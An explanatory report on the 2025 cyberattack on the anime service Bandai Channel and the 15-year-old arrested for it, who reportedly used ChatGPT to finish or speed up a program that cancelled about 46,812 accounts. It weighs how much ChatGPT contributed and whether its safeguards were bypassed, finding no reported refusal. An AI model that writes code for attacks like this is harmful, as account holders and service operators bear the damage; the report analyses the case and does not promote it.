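# The Bandai Channel cyberattack and the 15-year-old said to have used ChatGPT

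## The case in outline and how Japan handles a suspect of 15

On 4 November 2025, someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service in Japan, without the account holders' consent. In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old high school student on suspicion of carrying out the attack. According to the police, he found a security flaw in the service's system and used ChatGPT to make the program that cancelled the accounts. The police also say he has admitted the allegation. No court ruling on the case has come to light.

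The arrest was made in July 2026, but the attack happened earlier. The version of ChatGPT relevant to what it would or would not do for him is therefore one that was available no later than 4 November 2025.

Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* describes Bandai Channel as a subscription service for anime and *tokusatsu* (live-action shows built around special effects). The service's operator, Bandai Namco Filmworks, also licenses anime abroad, including the long-running *Gundam* robot series, according to the company's newsletter *バンダイナムコフィルムワークスのグローバル拡大戦略*. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, responds to requests typed in ordinary language with text, which can include working computer code.

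Account cancellation here means ending a member's registration. The Japanese word is *taikai*, the ordinary term for leaving a membership. Some English-language reports, including NDTV's *15-Year-Old Arrested In Japan For Using ChatGPT To Delete 46,000 Anime Accounts*, call it deletion.

### Timeline

- **4 November 2025:** Between 5 p.m. and 8:46 p.m., according to the police, the student sends false information to the operator's server and cancels the accounts.
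- **6 November 2025:** Bandai Namco Filmworks suspends the service. It reports the attack to the police the same month.
- **December 2025:** The service reopens.
- **June 2026:** Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) arrests the student for the first time, on suspicion of unauthorized access.
- **4 July 2026:** The MPD arrests him again, on suspicion of fraudulent obstruction of business.
- **6 July 2026:** The second arrest becomes public.

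*Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026), from the news agency Jiji Press, gives the hours of the attack and the grounds for both arrests. *Japanese teen arrested for cyberattack that unsubscribed over 46,000 anime accounts*, a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times, gives the dates of 6 November and 4 July. *AI 犯罪年齡下探！日本 15 歲少年用 ChatGPT 寫惡意程式，強制 4.6 萬人自動退會萬代串流會員* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews, covers the police announcement on 6 July.

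### What an arrest on suspicion means

When Japanese police announce an arrest, they name the suspected offence. The person arrested is a suspect (*higisha*) at that point. A guide to criminal procedure from Saitama Prefectural Police explains that a suspect becomes a defendant (*hikokunin*) only when a prosecutor indicts them. Neither the arrest, which is part of the investigation, nor an admission reported by police establishes guilt.

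In Japan, a prosecutor can indict a 15-year-old only after the case has gone to a family court and that court has sent it back to the prosecutor. English-language news often describes an arrested person as "facing charges", but that phrase is wrong for a 15-year-old at this stage. It is premature even for an adult, since the prosecutor may never indict.

Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the boy's first arrest, in June, was for logging in to the platform with another user's account, and that the investigation that followed linked him to the mass cancellation. The second arrest was therefore over the cancellation, which had happened seven months before the first arrest, and not over a new attack.

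### The two offences

The June arrest rested on the *Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access* (1999), available in English from Japanese Law Translation. The law protects networked computers behind an access control feature, meaning a check that lifts a restriction once the user enters the right code. The code is typically a password but can also be made from a fingerprint, a voice or a signature. A person commits the offence by getting past the check over the network without permission. That can mean entering someone else's code, or sending other information or commands that evade the restriction, whether it is on the computer itself or on another that guards it. The maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment or a fine of 1 million yen.

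Logging in with another user's account fits the first of these routes. The offence doesn't require damage, profit or data theft, so the police could arrest him for a single login without showing who caused the cancellations.

The July arrest rested on Article 233 of the *Penal Code* (1907), again in Japanese Law Translation's English version, which covers anyone who damages another person's credibility or obstructs their business by spreading false rumours or using fraudulent means. The alleged offence here is obstruction by fraudulent means, called *gikei gyōmu bōgai* in Jiji Press' *４．６万アカウントを退会処理＝「バンダイチャンネル」、無断で*. It requires that the suspect used deception and obstructed the business by doing so. According to police, the deception was the false information he sent to the server, and the obstruction included the suspension of the service. The maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment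 or a fine of 500,000 yen.

The wording of another Penal Code offence, Article 234-2, looks closer to what the police describe. It covers obstructing business by interfering with a computer, including by "inputting false data or giving unauthorized commands", and carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. Article 168-2 covers making or running a program that gives a computer commands against its user's intention, which is roughly what people mean by malware. Several news reports call the student's program malware or a malicious program, but neither provision is the reported ground for either arrest. The choice of the lighter obstruction offence affects later stages of the procedure.

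Neither unauthorized access nor fraudulent obstruction has an element that depends on how the offender made his tools. A court could therefore find that the suspect committed both without deciding how much of the program came from ChatGPT.

### Old enough for criminal responsibility

The age of criminal responsibility in Japan is 14 at the time of the act, according to a Courts of Japan leaflet on juvenile hearings. The police cannot arrest a child under that age. They make inquiries and can refer the case to a child guidance center, a local welfare body.

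The threshold applies to the student's age on the day of the attack, but the reports give only his age at arrest. Jiji Press reported that he was in the third and last year of junior high school at the time of the attack. Pupils turn 15 during that school year, which runs from April to March, so he was 14 or 15 on 4 November 2025 and met the threshold either way. Some pupils in the year below him would still have been 13 on that date, and the police could not have treated them as criminal suspects.

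### From the police to the family court

Japan treats minors differently from adults even when they are old enough to be criminally responsible. The *Juveniles Act* (1948), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, applies to everyone under 20, with separate rules for those aged 18 and 19. Its stated purpose is the sound development of juveniles, and its measures are meant to rehabilitate them.

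According to the guide from Saitama Prefectural Police, officers investigate suspects aged 14 to 19 in the same way as those aged 20 or over. If the offence carries at most a fine, they send the case straight to the family court. Both offences here carry imprisonment, so the case first goes to a prosecutor, who completes the investigation, adds an opinion on how to deal with the juvenile, and sends the case to the family court.

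At this point, a prosecutor decides whether to indict an adult suspect, but must refer a juvenile's case to the family court under Article 42 if there are grounds for suspicion. *少年法の仕組み*, a short explainer from Japan's Ministry of Justice, says that every juvenile case goes to the family court, which decides the outcome. It lists no exceptions.

The Juveniles Act limits custody both before and after a case is referred to the family court. A prosecutor may ask a judge for ordinary detention only where it is unavoidable. The alternative is a juvenile classification home, which holds young people while specialists assess them. A stay there can last up to ten days before referral. After referral, the family court may keep a juvenile there for two weeks and renew the period once. The stay can last up to eight weeks if the court needs to hear witnesses or experts, or carry out an inspection, to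 establish the facts of an offence that carries imprisonment.

The court then makes its own inquiry, which covers much more than the offence. Its investigating officers can interview the juvenile, the parents and others who know them. Article 9 calls for the inquiry to consider the juvenile's conduct, background, temperament and surroundings, and to use medical, psychological, educational and sociological knowledge as far as possible. In a case like this one, the officers could ask how a boy who taught himself to program came to use the skill this way, and perhaps what he asked a chatbot to do. The answers would help the court decide what to do with him more than whether he committed the offence.

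After the inquiry, the judge may close the case without a hearing, refer it to the child welfare authorities, return it to the prosecutors or open a hearing. The court closes a case without a hearing when the offence is minor and when the court's educational work with the juvenile has removed the risk of another offence, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *少年審判について* (2022). An attack that cancelled tens of thousands of accounts would be hard to call minor, so a hearing seems more likely, though this is a guess.

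### The hearing and the protective measures

A juvenile hearing is very different from a trial. Article 22 closes it to the public and requires the judge to conduct it "cordially and amicably", in a way that leads the juvenile to reflect on what he did. Normally no prosecutor attends. The court may admit one if it needs help establishing the facts, but only where the crime carries more than three years' imprisonment.

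Fraudulent obstruction and unauthorized access both have a maximum sentence of exactly three years, so the court could not bring in a prosecutor on these two suspicions, even if the facts were in dispute. It could do so for the heavier computer offence, which has a five-year maximum. The same threshold applies to the court's power to appoint a lawyer for a juvenile who has none. The student or his parents can still appoint one without the court's permission.

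If the court finds that he committed the offence and that he needs intervention, it has three protective measures to choose from. (The official English translation calls them dispositions for rehabilitation.) The leaflet from Courts of Japan explains when each is appropriate:

- Probation leaves the juvenile in the community, under the supervision of a probation officer and a volunteer.
- A children's self-reliance support facility or a children's home is a welfare placement in an open setting, and the court uses it for comparatively young offenders.
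- A juvenile training school holds the juvenile and gives correctional education. It is for those who run a strong risk of reoffending and would struggle to reform in the community.

The court can delay its decision and put the juvenile under trial observation, during which an investigating officer advises him and watches how he lives. It can then hold a further hearing to decide the outcome. The Juveniles Act sets no fixed length for the observation, only "a reasonable period". The court can also impose no measure, according to the Supreme Court of Japan, either because the juvenile no longer seems likely to reoffend or because the court is not satisfied that he did what the police alleged.

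### Return to prosecutors

A 15-year-old can still face criminal punishment. Under Article 20, the family court sends a case back to the prosecutors (*gyakusō*, or "reverse referral") if the offence carries imprisonment and the court considers a criminal penalty appropriate, given the nature and circumstances of the crime. The Courts of Japan list the juvenile's maturity, character and past delinquency among what the judge weighs. Both offences carry imprisonment, but it is much more doubtful that a court would consider a criminal penalty appropriate for a 15-year-old with no reported grudge and no reported profit.

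For some crimes, the family court must normally return the case to prosecutors. For offenders under 18, this rule covers only intentional crimes that cause a death and are committed at 16 or older, so it does not apply here.

If a case goes back to the prosecutor, Article 45 requires an indictment where there is enough suspicion to support one, with exceptions for new facts or changed circumstances. The juvenile then becomes a defendant in a criminal court, and only at that point is it accurate to say that he faces charges. The criminal court can still return him to the family court if it thinks a protective measure would be better. If it sentenced him to imprisonment without suspending the sentence, it would set a minimum and a maximum term, and he could serve the time in a juvenile training school until he turned 16.

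### The ban on identifying him

Article 61 of the Juveniles Act forbids newspapers and other publications to print articles or photographs that would let readers identify a juvenile by name, age, occupation, residence, appearance or similar details. The ban covers juveniles before the family court and people on trial for a crime they committed as juveniles. The only exception is for people indicted for a crime they committed at 18 or 19. That exception would not apply to this student, so his identity would stay protected even in a criminal trial. The Act sets no penalty for breaking the ban, but the news reports on the case have left out his name.

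### Where the case stands

The second arrest is the last publicly reported step. A search of Japanese and English news and web pages on 6 December 2026 found no report that the case had reached a family court or that one had made a decision. The law required prosecutors to refer the case to a family court if they found grounds for suspicion. They very likely found such grounds, since the suspect had reportedly confessed.

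The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because hearings are closed and a family court can finish a case without announcing it publicly. If the court placed him in a classification home during the summer, the eight-week maximum stay would have ended well before December, and the court may already have decided. If it chose trial observation, the case may still be open.

The outcome might become known in two ways. Under Article 31-2, the victim of an offence can ask the family court for the date of its ruling, the operative part and a summary of the reasons, within three years of the ruling becoming final. This seems to include Bandai Namco Filmworks, which could then choose to comment. The case could also be returned to prosecutors and lead to an indictment, in which case a criminal trial would put evidence before an open court. Otherwise, the public account of the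 attack will still depend on what the company and the police have chosen to release.

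## What the company and the police have reported

Almost everything the public knows about the attack comes from Bandai Namco Filmworks and the MPD. The company began publishing notices to its members in November 2025, when its service was down and the police had not announced a suspect. Those notices, as news outlets reported them, do not mention AI. The police first mentioned ChatGPT when they briefed reporters in July 2026, eight months after the attack and following the second arrest.

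### The company's notices

The company posted its first notice on its website on 6 November 2025, two days after the cancellations, and warned that some data might have leaked, according to am730's *日本中學生涉用ChatGPT生成軟件 網攻刪除萬代動畫頻道逾4.6萬會籍 遭警兩度拘捕*. The Hong Kong outlet draws on the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese national daily.

Botcrawl's *Bandai Data Breach Shuts Down Bandai Channel After Hack*, written while the service was still down, dates the notice to 7 November. Unlike reports on the arrest, it also says that the company first described a malfunction that had removed some users from the service, and said that unauthorized access appeared to be the cause. Caution is natural in a first notice, since a company that finds thousands of memberships gone may not know at once whether its own software failed. But if the police account is right, the company had already tried to block the person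 responsible, so it probably suspected more than a malfunction.

The cancellations affected some members, but the company closed the service to all of them. Jiji Press reported that it did so out of concern about unauthorized access. A smaller step might not have been enough because, according to the police account, blocking the attacker's connection had failed repeatedly. Until the company repaired the vulnerability, it could not rule out another intrusion by him or someone else. Taking everything offline would stop further cancellations and protect any data that was still safe. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, and the company may have had other reasons.

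The service reopened on 19 December, 43 days after it closed, once the company had improved its security and added measures against similar attacks, am730 reported. According to Antoniuk, the company said at the time that the disruption had forced it to keep the platform offline while it repaired its systems and refunded subscribers.

NDTV reports that the company notified affected customers individually and asked those whose memberships had been cancelled to register again. The company also announced refunds of subscription fees charged during the disruption. Members whose accounts were not cancelled could therefore be owed refunds too, since nobody could use the service while it was closed.

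The company also warned customers about phishing and impersonation emails, which pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or payment details. The risk was higher than usual because the company was asking people to register again and offering refunds, so customers would have been expecting emails about both. A fraudster with a list of members' email addresses could have copied either message.

After the July arrest became public, the company said it would keep strengthening its information security so that members could use the service with confidence. 楊 (2026) reported this in *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday.

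### Accounts cancelled and data possibly exposed

The police say that the student cancelled 46,812 accounts. According to Jiji Press, the company said that up to 1,366,000 items of personal information, including email addresses, might have leaked.

The number of cancelled accounts is an exact count, which a company can get by comparing members' statuses before and after the attack. The figure for personal information is a maximum. Companies often have to report a maximum after a breach because they can tell from their records which data an intruder could have reached more clearly than which data he copied. The number of items taken could be far lower.

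Jiji Press does not define an "item". The 1,366,000 items would cover that many members if each item is a member's whole record, or about 683,000 if an email address and a nickname count as two items. Either way, the possible exposure extends far beyond the 46,812 cancelled accounts, and a member who noticed nothing wrong in November 2025 may still have had data exposed. The figure does not establish that the student stole 1.37 million people's data.

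The police say he obtained some data. 楊 reports that it included email addresses and nicknames, while Automaton lists email addresses and usernames. Neither gives a number or mentions passwords or payment card details, but their absence from short news reports is poor evidence that they were safe. Botcrawl's early account noted that the company had not said whether the breach exposed passwords or payment card details.

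According to NDTV, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had published or misused the leaked data. The police told reporters in July that they had found no misuse either. These statements support each other to some extent, because the company can watch for its members' data online and hear complaints from customers, while investigators can question the suspect and examine his equipment. But both could miss small-scale misuse, because a member who receives a phishing email usually can't tell where the sender found the address.

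Neither the company nor the police gave a figure for the financial loss in the reports on the arrest. The refunds, the repairs and six weeks without a working service must have cost the company money. The number of cancelled accounts is a poor basis for estimating the loss, because some of those members may have registered again as soon as the service reopened, while others may have left for good.

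### The police account

The police allege that the student found the vulnerability himself and sent the false information to the company's server from his own computer. They also suspect that he used the vulnerability to obtain account information, according to The Straits Times.

The company noticed the damage and took countermeasures, including blocking his access. The police say he kept going by changing his IP address about 30 times. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and blocking one address doesn't stop someone who returns with another.

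At least some of this probably happened on the evening of 4 November, because the arrest concerns cancellations made that evening and the police say the cancellations continued after the first block. If he made all 30 or so address changes between 5 p.m. and 8:46 p.m., they came seven or eight minutes apart on average. The company would then have been responding during the attack, two days before it closed the service.

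The company went to the police that November. Investigators then traced the student through communication records. These records typically show which IP addresses contacted a server and when, and an internet provider can often match an address to a customer. Because a whole household may share a connection, the police need other evidence to show who was using it, such as traces on a computer or a statement from the person. They say the student used his own computer and has admitted the allegation. Jiji Press does not report what, if anything, investigators found on the computer.

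The public case against him therefore depends largely on his admission, which fits the rest of the account. The police had records leading to him before they arrested him over the cancellations, and the company's closure of the service is independent evidence that something serious happened. A false confession is unlikely because it would have to coincide with both the records and his technical background, although the public has seen neither the records nor the full text of what he told the police.

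### How fast the accounts disappeared

The police figures show 46,812 cancellations between 5 p.m. and 8:46 p.m., an average of about 207 a minute.

Some kind of program must have cancelled the accounts. At ten seconds per account, a person could cancel only about 1,360 during the attack and would need 130 hours without a break to cancel them all. The number of accounts and the approximate length of the attack are enough to show this, even without the student's admission. The Straits Times reports that the attack ended at around 8:45 p.m., which doesn't change the conclusion.

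The figure of 207 a minute is an average, and the pace was probably uneven. If the company's blocks interrupted the program, it must have run faster than that the rest of the time.

Three or four requests a second is an ordinary speed for a simple script, so the student could have reached it with code he wrote alone, copied from someone else or got from ChatGPT. The speed is also a poor measure of his skill, since it depends partly on how quickly the company's server responds. Programs could do repetitive work this fast decades before chatbots existed, so the figure of 46,812 accounts in under four hours is not evidence of a powerful new tool.

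### His background and stated motive

According to the police, the student started learning to program around the fourth grade of elementary school, when children in Japan are nine or ten. Jiji Press reported in Japanese that he taught himself. By November 2025, he would have been programming for about five years. Antoniuk reported that he also told investigators he enjoyed analysing network communications.

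This background is relevant to judging AI's part in the attack. According to the police, he had years of programming practice and an interest in how online services communicate, and he found the vulnerability himself, so he did not depend on a chatbot for everything. None of the reports describes how good a programmer he was, however, and five years of a child's hobby could produce anything from a few small games to professional-level work.

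He told the police that he had no grudge against the company. *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, Hiru News' repost of a report by the *Asahi Shimbun*, another Japanese daily, quotes him as saying that he "did it because there were many accounts I could log into". In The Straits Times' version, he "happened to be able to access the information". Laguna, in *15-Year-Old Student Arrested for Using ChatGPT to Hack Bandai Namco Anime Service*, writes that the teenager wanted to test his technical abilities. That is a plausible reading of his reported words, but Laguna's account is several steps removed from the police, and the agencies' reports don't include this motive.

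In the quotations, the student describes an opportunity more than a motive. Being able to log in to many accounts might explain why he looked around, but not why he cancelled them, which brought him no reported benefit. The changes of IP address also fit poorly with his casual tone. Someone acting out of curiosity might stop when blocked, but the police say he found a way back in about 30 times. Perhaps getting past each block became part of the attraction, but that is speculation, and the family court's investigating officers are much better placed to find out.

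The boy spoke to investigators, the police chose what to pass on, reporters wrote it down in Japanese, and others translated it. Any of these steps may have caused the differences between the published versions, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the exact wording of an English quotation.

### Where the reports disagree

Reports differ on the date of the 15-year-old's second arrest. Kyodo's report in The Straits Times gives 4 July, as does am730, while Hiru News gives 6 July. Jiji Press's Japanese text states only that police had arrested him "by the 6th", which fits both dates. Most likely, police arrested him on Saturday 4 July and told reporters on Monday 6 July, and someone later mistook the announcement date for the arrest date. Automaton gives only June, the month of his first arrest, and so treats the two arrests as one.

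According to am730, the police released the student on 13 June after his first arrest. Laguna gives that as the date of his detention. Depending on which is correct, he was either free for three weeks before the police arrested him again or may have been in custody for much of that time. The release is better supported, because am730 worked from the *Yomiuri Shimbun*'s coverage, while Laguna's article retells another English-language site's account of a Japanese newspaper report. Neither is a police document, so the date is still somewhat uncertain.

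By the company's own dates, the service was down for just over six weeks, from 6 November to 19 December. These dates are the most reliable, because the company ran the service and its members would have noticed if it had announced a reopening that had not happened. Business Today's *From ChatGPT to cybercrime?* puts the disruption at nearly a month. Jiji Press's English report says the company suspended the service "briefly", but its Japanese report uses *ichiji teishi*, a temporary stop, which can be of any length.

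The streaming service closed completely, as Jiji Press and Botcrawl both report. Kyodo's report in The Straits Times describes the company's operations as "partially disrupted", which can be accurate because Bandai Namco Filmworks also makes and licenses anime. That description of the company became a wrong description of the streaming service in NDTV's article, which says the company suspended "parts of its service", and in IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts*, which says it took "several features offline".

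Jiji Press reports that the company went to the police in November 2025. IBTimes UK gives December, perhaps because The Straits Times mentions the contact with the police directly after the reopening. Jiji Press' date is preferable because it comes with the agency's account of the investigation.

Accounts differ on how many attacks there were. Automaton and 楊 report repeated illegal access, while Jiji Press and Kyodo describe an attack on a single evening. Both versions could be true, because the July arrest concerns the mass cancellation on 4 November, and the student may have logged in to members' accounts at other times. The June arrest was for this kind of access.

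Both arrests concerned Bandai Channel, but the coverage of the first could easily mislead readers into thinking he had a record of unrelated offences. Hiru News mentions suspicion of "other computer-related crimes", and IBTimes UK remarks that the attack was not his first run-in with the police.

Translation also made some of the police's claims sound firmer. In Jiji Press' Japanese text, the student "surfaced" (*fujō shita*) when investigators examined the records, which is the usual way to describe someone becoming a suspect. In the English text, the police "identified the culprit", which assumes that he is guilty.

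The closest sources to the events are the company's notices, for the closure and the data, and the reports by Jiji Press, Kyodo and the Japanese dailies, for the arrests and the allegations. Those outlets' reporters were covering the police directly. The many foreign articles that repeat the figure of 46,812 don't confirm it, because they all took it from this small group of reports.

### Claims that no court has tested

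A company notice is good evidence of what the company did, such as when it closed its service or whether it offered refunds, because customers would know if those details were wrong. It is weaker evidence about the breach itself, which outsiders can't inspect. The company has reason to reassure members and to avoid describing its own security failures. But it would also suffer if it announced a low figure and later had to raise it, and the phrase "up to 1,366,000" protects it from that.

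A police briefing shows that officers made an arrest, what offence they suspected, and what they believe happened. Some claims, such as the number of cancellations, the times and the changes of address, rest on records that a court could check. Claims about what the student wanted depend almost entirely on his own words. A chat history could confirm his use of ChatGPT in detail, but the public has only the police's summary and a few quoted sentences.

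The police are also warning other teenagers. An investigator told the *Asahi Shimbun* that the anonymity of cyberspace may tempt people to commit crimes casually, and that the consequences can be grave. This aim may affect which details the police release, though it doesn't make their account of the attack less accurate. The reported use of ChatGPT is an obvious detail to include because many teenagers use the chatbot.

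These distinctions can be lost within hours. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is dated 6 July, the day the police made the arrest public. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", states that a 15-year-old used ChatGPT to help create the malicious program, and never uses the words "suspected" or "alleged". The entry classifies the case as an "AI incident" because the use of ChatGPT "directly contributed to the harm". A disclaimer adds that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts the monitor's incidents will count this one as established, although the entry is based on news coverage of a police allegation.

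## What ChatGPT is reported to have done

The police and the student both link ChatGPT to the program that cancelled the accounts, but news reports differ on how much of the program ChatGPT wrote. Jiji Press reports that the student made it using ChatGPT. The *Asahi Shimbun* quotes him as saying that he wrote the code himself and turned to ChatGPT because the code was slow. According to coverage based on the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, he told ChatGPT to complete the software.

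### What the police and the student said

Jiji Press's Japanese report of the police account says the student used ChatGPT to make the program himself (*jisaku*). The agency's English report says he used the chatbot "to create a malicious program and cancel the accounts", which loses the sense that he made it himself and translates *fusei* (improper or unauthorized) as the stronger "malicious". The English sentence could also be read to mean that ChatGPT helped cancel the accounts. Kyodo's wording in The Straits Times, that he allegedly created the program "with the assistance of ChatGPT", is closer to the Japanese.

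The *Asahi* report, which Hiru News reposted in English, has the most detailed statement. The student says he wrote the source code for the "withdrawal process" himself. He says he asked ChatGPT "since the processing was taking a long time", and then completed the code "in a different programming language".

If the quotation is accurate, a program existed before ChatGPT had any part in it. That program probably worked, because people usually discover that a program is slow by running it, but the student does not say whether he had run it on real accounts. The article's opening sentence is broader than the quotation. There he admits using ChatGPT "to build a programme" that deleted the accounts, with no mention of his claim to have written the code.

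The *Yomiuri* version comes from UDN's *網攻刪除動畫頻道逾4萬名會員 日本高一生被捕*, a Taiwanese report, and from am730 in Hong Kong. In both, the student says that after asking ChatGPT, he told it to complete the software. The articles' sentences match so closely that both probably use the same Chinese translation, so they should count as one source. Neither mentions code he had already written, though "complete" suggests he had started something.

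Translation may explain part of the difference. The usual Japanese verb for completing something, *kansei saseru*, has the same form as "make someone complete". A Japanese sentence meaning "I asked ChatGPT and completed it" could have become "I asked ChatGPT and had it complete it" in Chinese. This is a guess, because neither Chinese-language article gives his words in Japanese.

After quoting the student, UDN reports that the police "therefore" concluded that he had used generative AI to make the software. If that is right, the police claim about ChatGPT rests at least partly on what he told them, so the three accounts are not independent evidence that he used it. Their agreement makes it very likely that he told the police he had used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that anyone checked his statement against a record of his conversation with ChatGPT. Investigators may have done so without telling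 reporters.

The student might have overstated ChatGPT's role to look less responsible, or understated it out of pride in his programming. His claim to have written the cancellation code himself makes him look more culpable, which is some reason to believe it.

### ChatGPT's part at each stage

None of these reports credits ChatGPT with finding the vulnerability. Jiji Press, Antoniuk and Automaton all report that the student found it by analysing the service's network traffic. Laguna, who gives ChatGPT a large part in the attack, also says the boy found the flaw himself. The simplest explanation is that he found it without help, which fits his reported hobby. He could still have asked a chatbot about something he noticed in the traffic, and a short police briefing might have left that out.

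The police said he made the program using ChatGPT, but he said he had written the code himself. These accounts are easiest to reconcile if he wrote a first version alone and produced the final one with ChatGPT.

It is still unclear who wrote the final version. "I asked ChatGPT" could mean that he had it translate his code into another programming language, that he described what he wanted and received a new program, or that he asked for advice on a faster language and wrote the program himself. The *Yomiuri* version, in which ChatGPT completes the software, makes it more likely that the chatbot wrote most of the final code.

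Only the *Asahi* quotation connects ChatGPT with the program's speed. NDTV prints the same quotation and the Saudi newspaper Okaz retells it, so neither adds independent support. Jiji Press, Kyodo and the reports based on the *Yomiuri* don't mention a slow first version.

The quotation also gives his reason for asking ChatGPT, but not how well the answer worked. Rewriting a program in another language can make it many times faster or barely faster, depending on what was slowing it down. The final program cancelled about 207 accounts a minute on average, but nobody has published a speed for the first version.

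After the company blocked him, the student kept going by changing his IP address about 30 times. No report links ChatGPT to this last stage. Okaz, whose article is otherwise the most dramatic about AI, treats the IP changes as evidence of the boy's own ingenuity.

The reports closest to the police support only the claim that ChatGPT helped the student finish the program and may have made it faster. They don't connect ChatGPT with finding the flaw or getting past the blocks.

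### How later coverage enlarged its role

Some outlets give the program a larger role than the student did. His quotation in the *Asahi* concerns code for cancelling memberships, but NDTV describes a ChatGPT-assisted program that "automated unauthorised access to member accounts". UNIAN's *15-річний школяр зламав аніме-сервіс через ChatGPT і скасував 46 тисяч підписок*, a Ukrainian report that cites the *Asahi*, says the program both entered accounts and cancelled them. The program may have done both, because in UDN's version of the police account the student's software also helped him gain access, but nobody has reported that he asked ChatGPT for help with that. UNIAN also omits his claim to have written the first code himself, which limits ChatGPT's contribution more than any other detail in the *Asahi* report.

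Other outlets described ChatGPT as a tool for carrying out the attack, not just for making the program. Laguna reported that the student used ChatGPT to "infiltrate" the service and exploit the weak point, and that he caused the cancellations "by deploying the AI tool". This wording could suggest that the chatbot operated inside Bandai Channel's systems. In the police account, the student used ChatGPT to make the program, and his own computer sent the false information.

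Automaton's headline refers to "ChatGPT-generated malware", which presents ChatGPT's authorship as settled. The article itself says that the boy used ChatGPT to create "homebrew malware", a phrase that preserves the sense of *jisaku*. The headline would be right if ChatGPT wrote the whole final version, which the *Yomiuri* wording allows, but the *Asahi* quotation suggests otherwise.

"Malware" is also a doubtful word for the program, because police say the student ran it on his own computer, and it did what he wanted.

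Tamindir's Turkish report *15 Yaşındaki Çocuk, ChatGPT ile Tek Tıkla On Binlerce Hesabı Sildi* makes the largest claims. Its title says the boy deleted tens of thousands of accounts with one click, and the report says he wrote no code and appears to have made OpenAI's safety measures useless. It names no source for any of these claims.

The claim about the code contradicts the only detailed statement attributed to him. The single click is hard to reconcile with an attack that lasted almost four hours and needed about 30 changes of address. No report from Japan describes ChatGPT refusing him or him getting around a refusal. If he never told ChatGPT what the program was for, he may not have had to defeat its protections. A request to make slow code faster is ordinary and could look the same from a student with a harmless project. Tamindir seems to infer that he defeated the protections because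 ChatGPT would refuse to write a program for attacking a website. Its article ends with the hope that OpenAI will strengthen its safeguards after the incident.

Okaz reports facts that the others leave out, including that the boy taught himself to program, loved analysing networks and wrote the original code. Yet it calls ChatGPT his "secret weapon" and concludes that the case "conclusively proves" that AI lets a teenage amateur bring down the servers of giant companies. A single case can't prove that, and this one is a poor example of an amateur who depended on AI. Okaz also says the boy asked ChatGPT to "refine and rewrite" his code, which goes further than the quotation.

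### The machine-written summaries

Two of the texts that enlarge ChatGPT's role are labelled as AI-generated. One is the "AI generated" summary that The Straits Times placed above Kyodo's report. Kyodo wrote that the student "allegedly" used the program. The summary omits that word and describes the program as "created with ChatGPT to exploit a system vulnerability". It also links ChatGPT more closely to the vulnerability than Kyodo does. Kyodo mentions the program in one paragraph and the vulnerability in another, where it says only that the police suspect the student discovered and exploited the vulnerability.

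The entry in the OECD's incident monitor makes a weaker claim about who made the program, saying that the student used ChatGPT "to help create" it. But the explanation for the classification, also labelled "AI generated", calls Bandai Channel a "critical service". That term normally refers to services such as hospitals, banks or electricity, not an anime subscription.

If the final program came partly from ChatGPT and the student used it in the attack, the OECD entry is right that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. But it leaves out that he found the flaw himself and, by his own account, had already written code to do the same job. Readers cannot tell from the entry whether the harm would have been smaller without AI. The monitor lists the AI system's task as "content generation", which would be true whether ChatGPT had written all of the program or only a few lines.

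An incident database should list the Bandai Channel case as a reported use of ChatGPT in a suspected crime, not as a confirmed case of AI enabling an attack the suspect could not have carried out himself.

### Could he have done it without ChatGPT?

The student's own words are the best evidence that ChatGPT made the mass damage possible. He found his existing program too slow, so he asked ChatGPT, finished the program in another language and cancelled 46,812 accounts in one evening. If he knew that language poorly or not at all, learning it could have taken him weeks, while ChatGPT could have given him working code in minutes.

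Speed mattered because the company was trying to stop him. Nobody has reported how much faster the final program was than the first version. If the first version had run at, hypothetically, a tenth of the final program's average speed, it would have cancelled only about 4,700 accounts by 8:46 p.m., and the company would have had more time to respond while most memberships were still intact.

His apparent lack of motive also strengthens this case. He reportedly had no grudge, and there is no sign that he made any money. Someone with so little reason to continue might have lost interest if he had to spend days on tedious reprogramming. AI help could make the most difference to someone like that, because it removes the work that would have given him time to stop.

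However, he seems to have done the hard parts himself. He had been programming for about five years, he found the vulnerability, and he wrote a first version that apparently worked. The service's system then accepted tens of thousands of cancellations that its members had not requested, a failure by the company that ChatGPT did not create. Programmers were also speeding up slow code long before chatbots existed, using manuals, online forums and help from more experienced friends.

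He could also have let a slow program run for longer. At a tenth of the speed, it would have needed about 37 hours and 40 minutes to cancel the same number of accounts. If it had started at 5 p.m. on 4 November, it would have finished at around 6:40 a.m. on 6 November, the day the company closed the service. It is doubtful that it could have kept running that long, since the company was already blocking him on the first evening. But he got around those blocks about 30 times, apparently without ChatGPT's help. His persistence also weakens the argument that a little extra programming would have put him off.

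How much ChatGPT contributed depends partly on which harm is in question. The company would probably have closed Bandai Channel even if the 15-year-old had cancelled only a few thousand accounts, because its concern was the intrusion itself. The closure probably cost it more than the cancellations did. The possible exposure of personal data also resulted from his access, which none of the Japanese reports attributes to ChatGPT.

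ChatGPT's contribution matters most for the number of accounts cancelled. A large effect on that number is plausible, but only if the first program was much slower and the student had no other quick way to improve it. The public evidence establishes neither. A small effect has better support, given the student's reported skills and the first version he had already written, but ChatGPT could still have made a large difference to the final number.

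### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is the record of his conversations with ChatGPT. It would show when he asked for help, whether he supplied his own code, how much of the final program ChatGPT wrote, and whether he revealed what the program was for. If he asked during the evening of 4 November, some of the cancellations could have come from the first version of the program, but if he asked weeks earlier, he had plenty of time to find help elsewhere.

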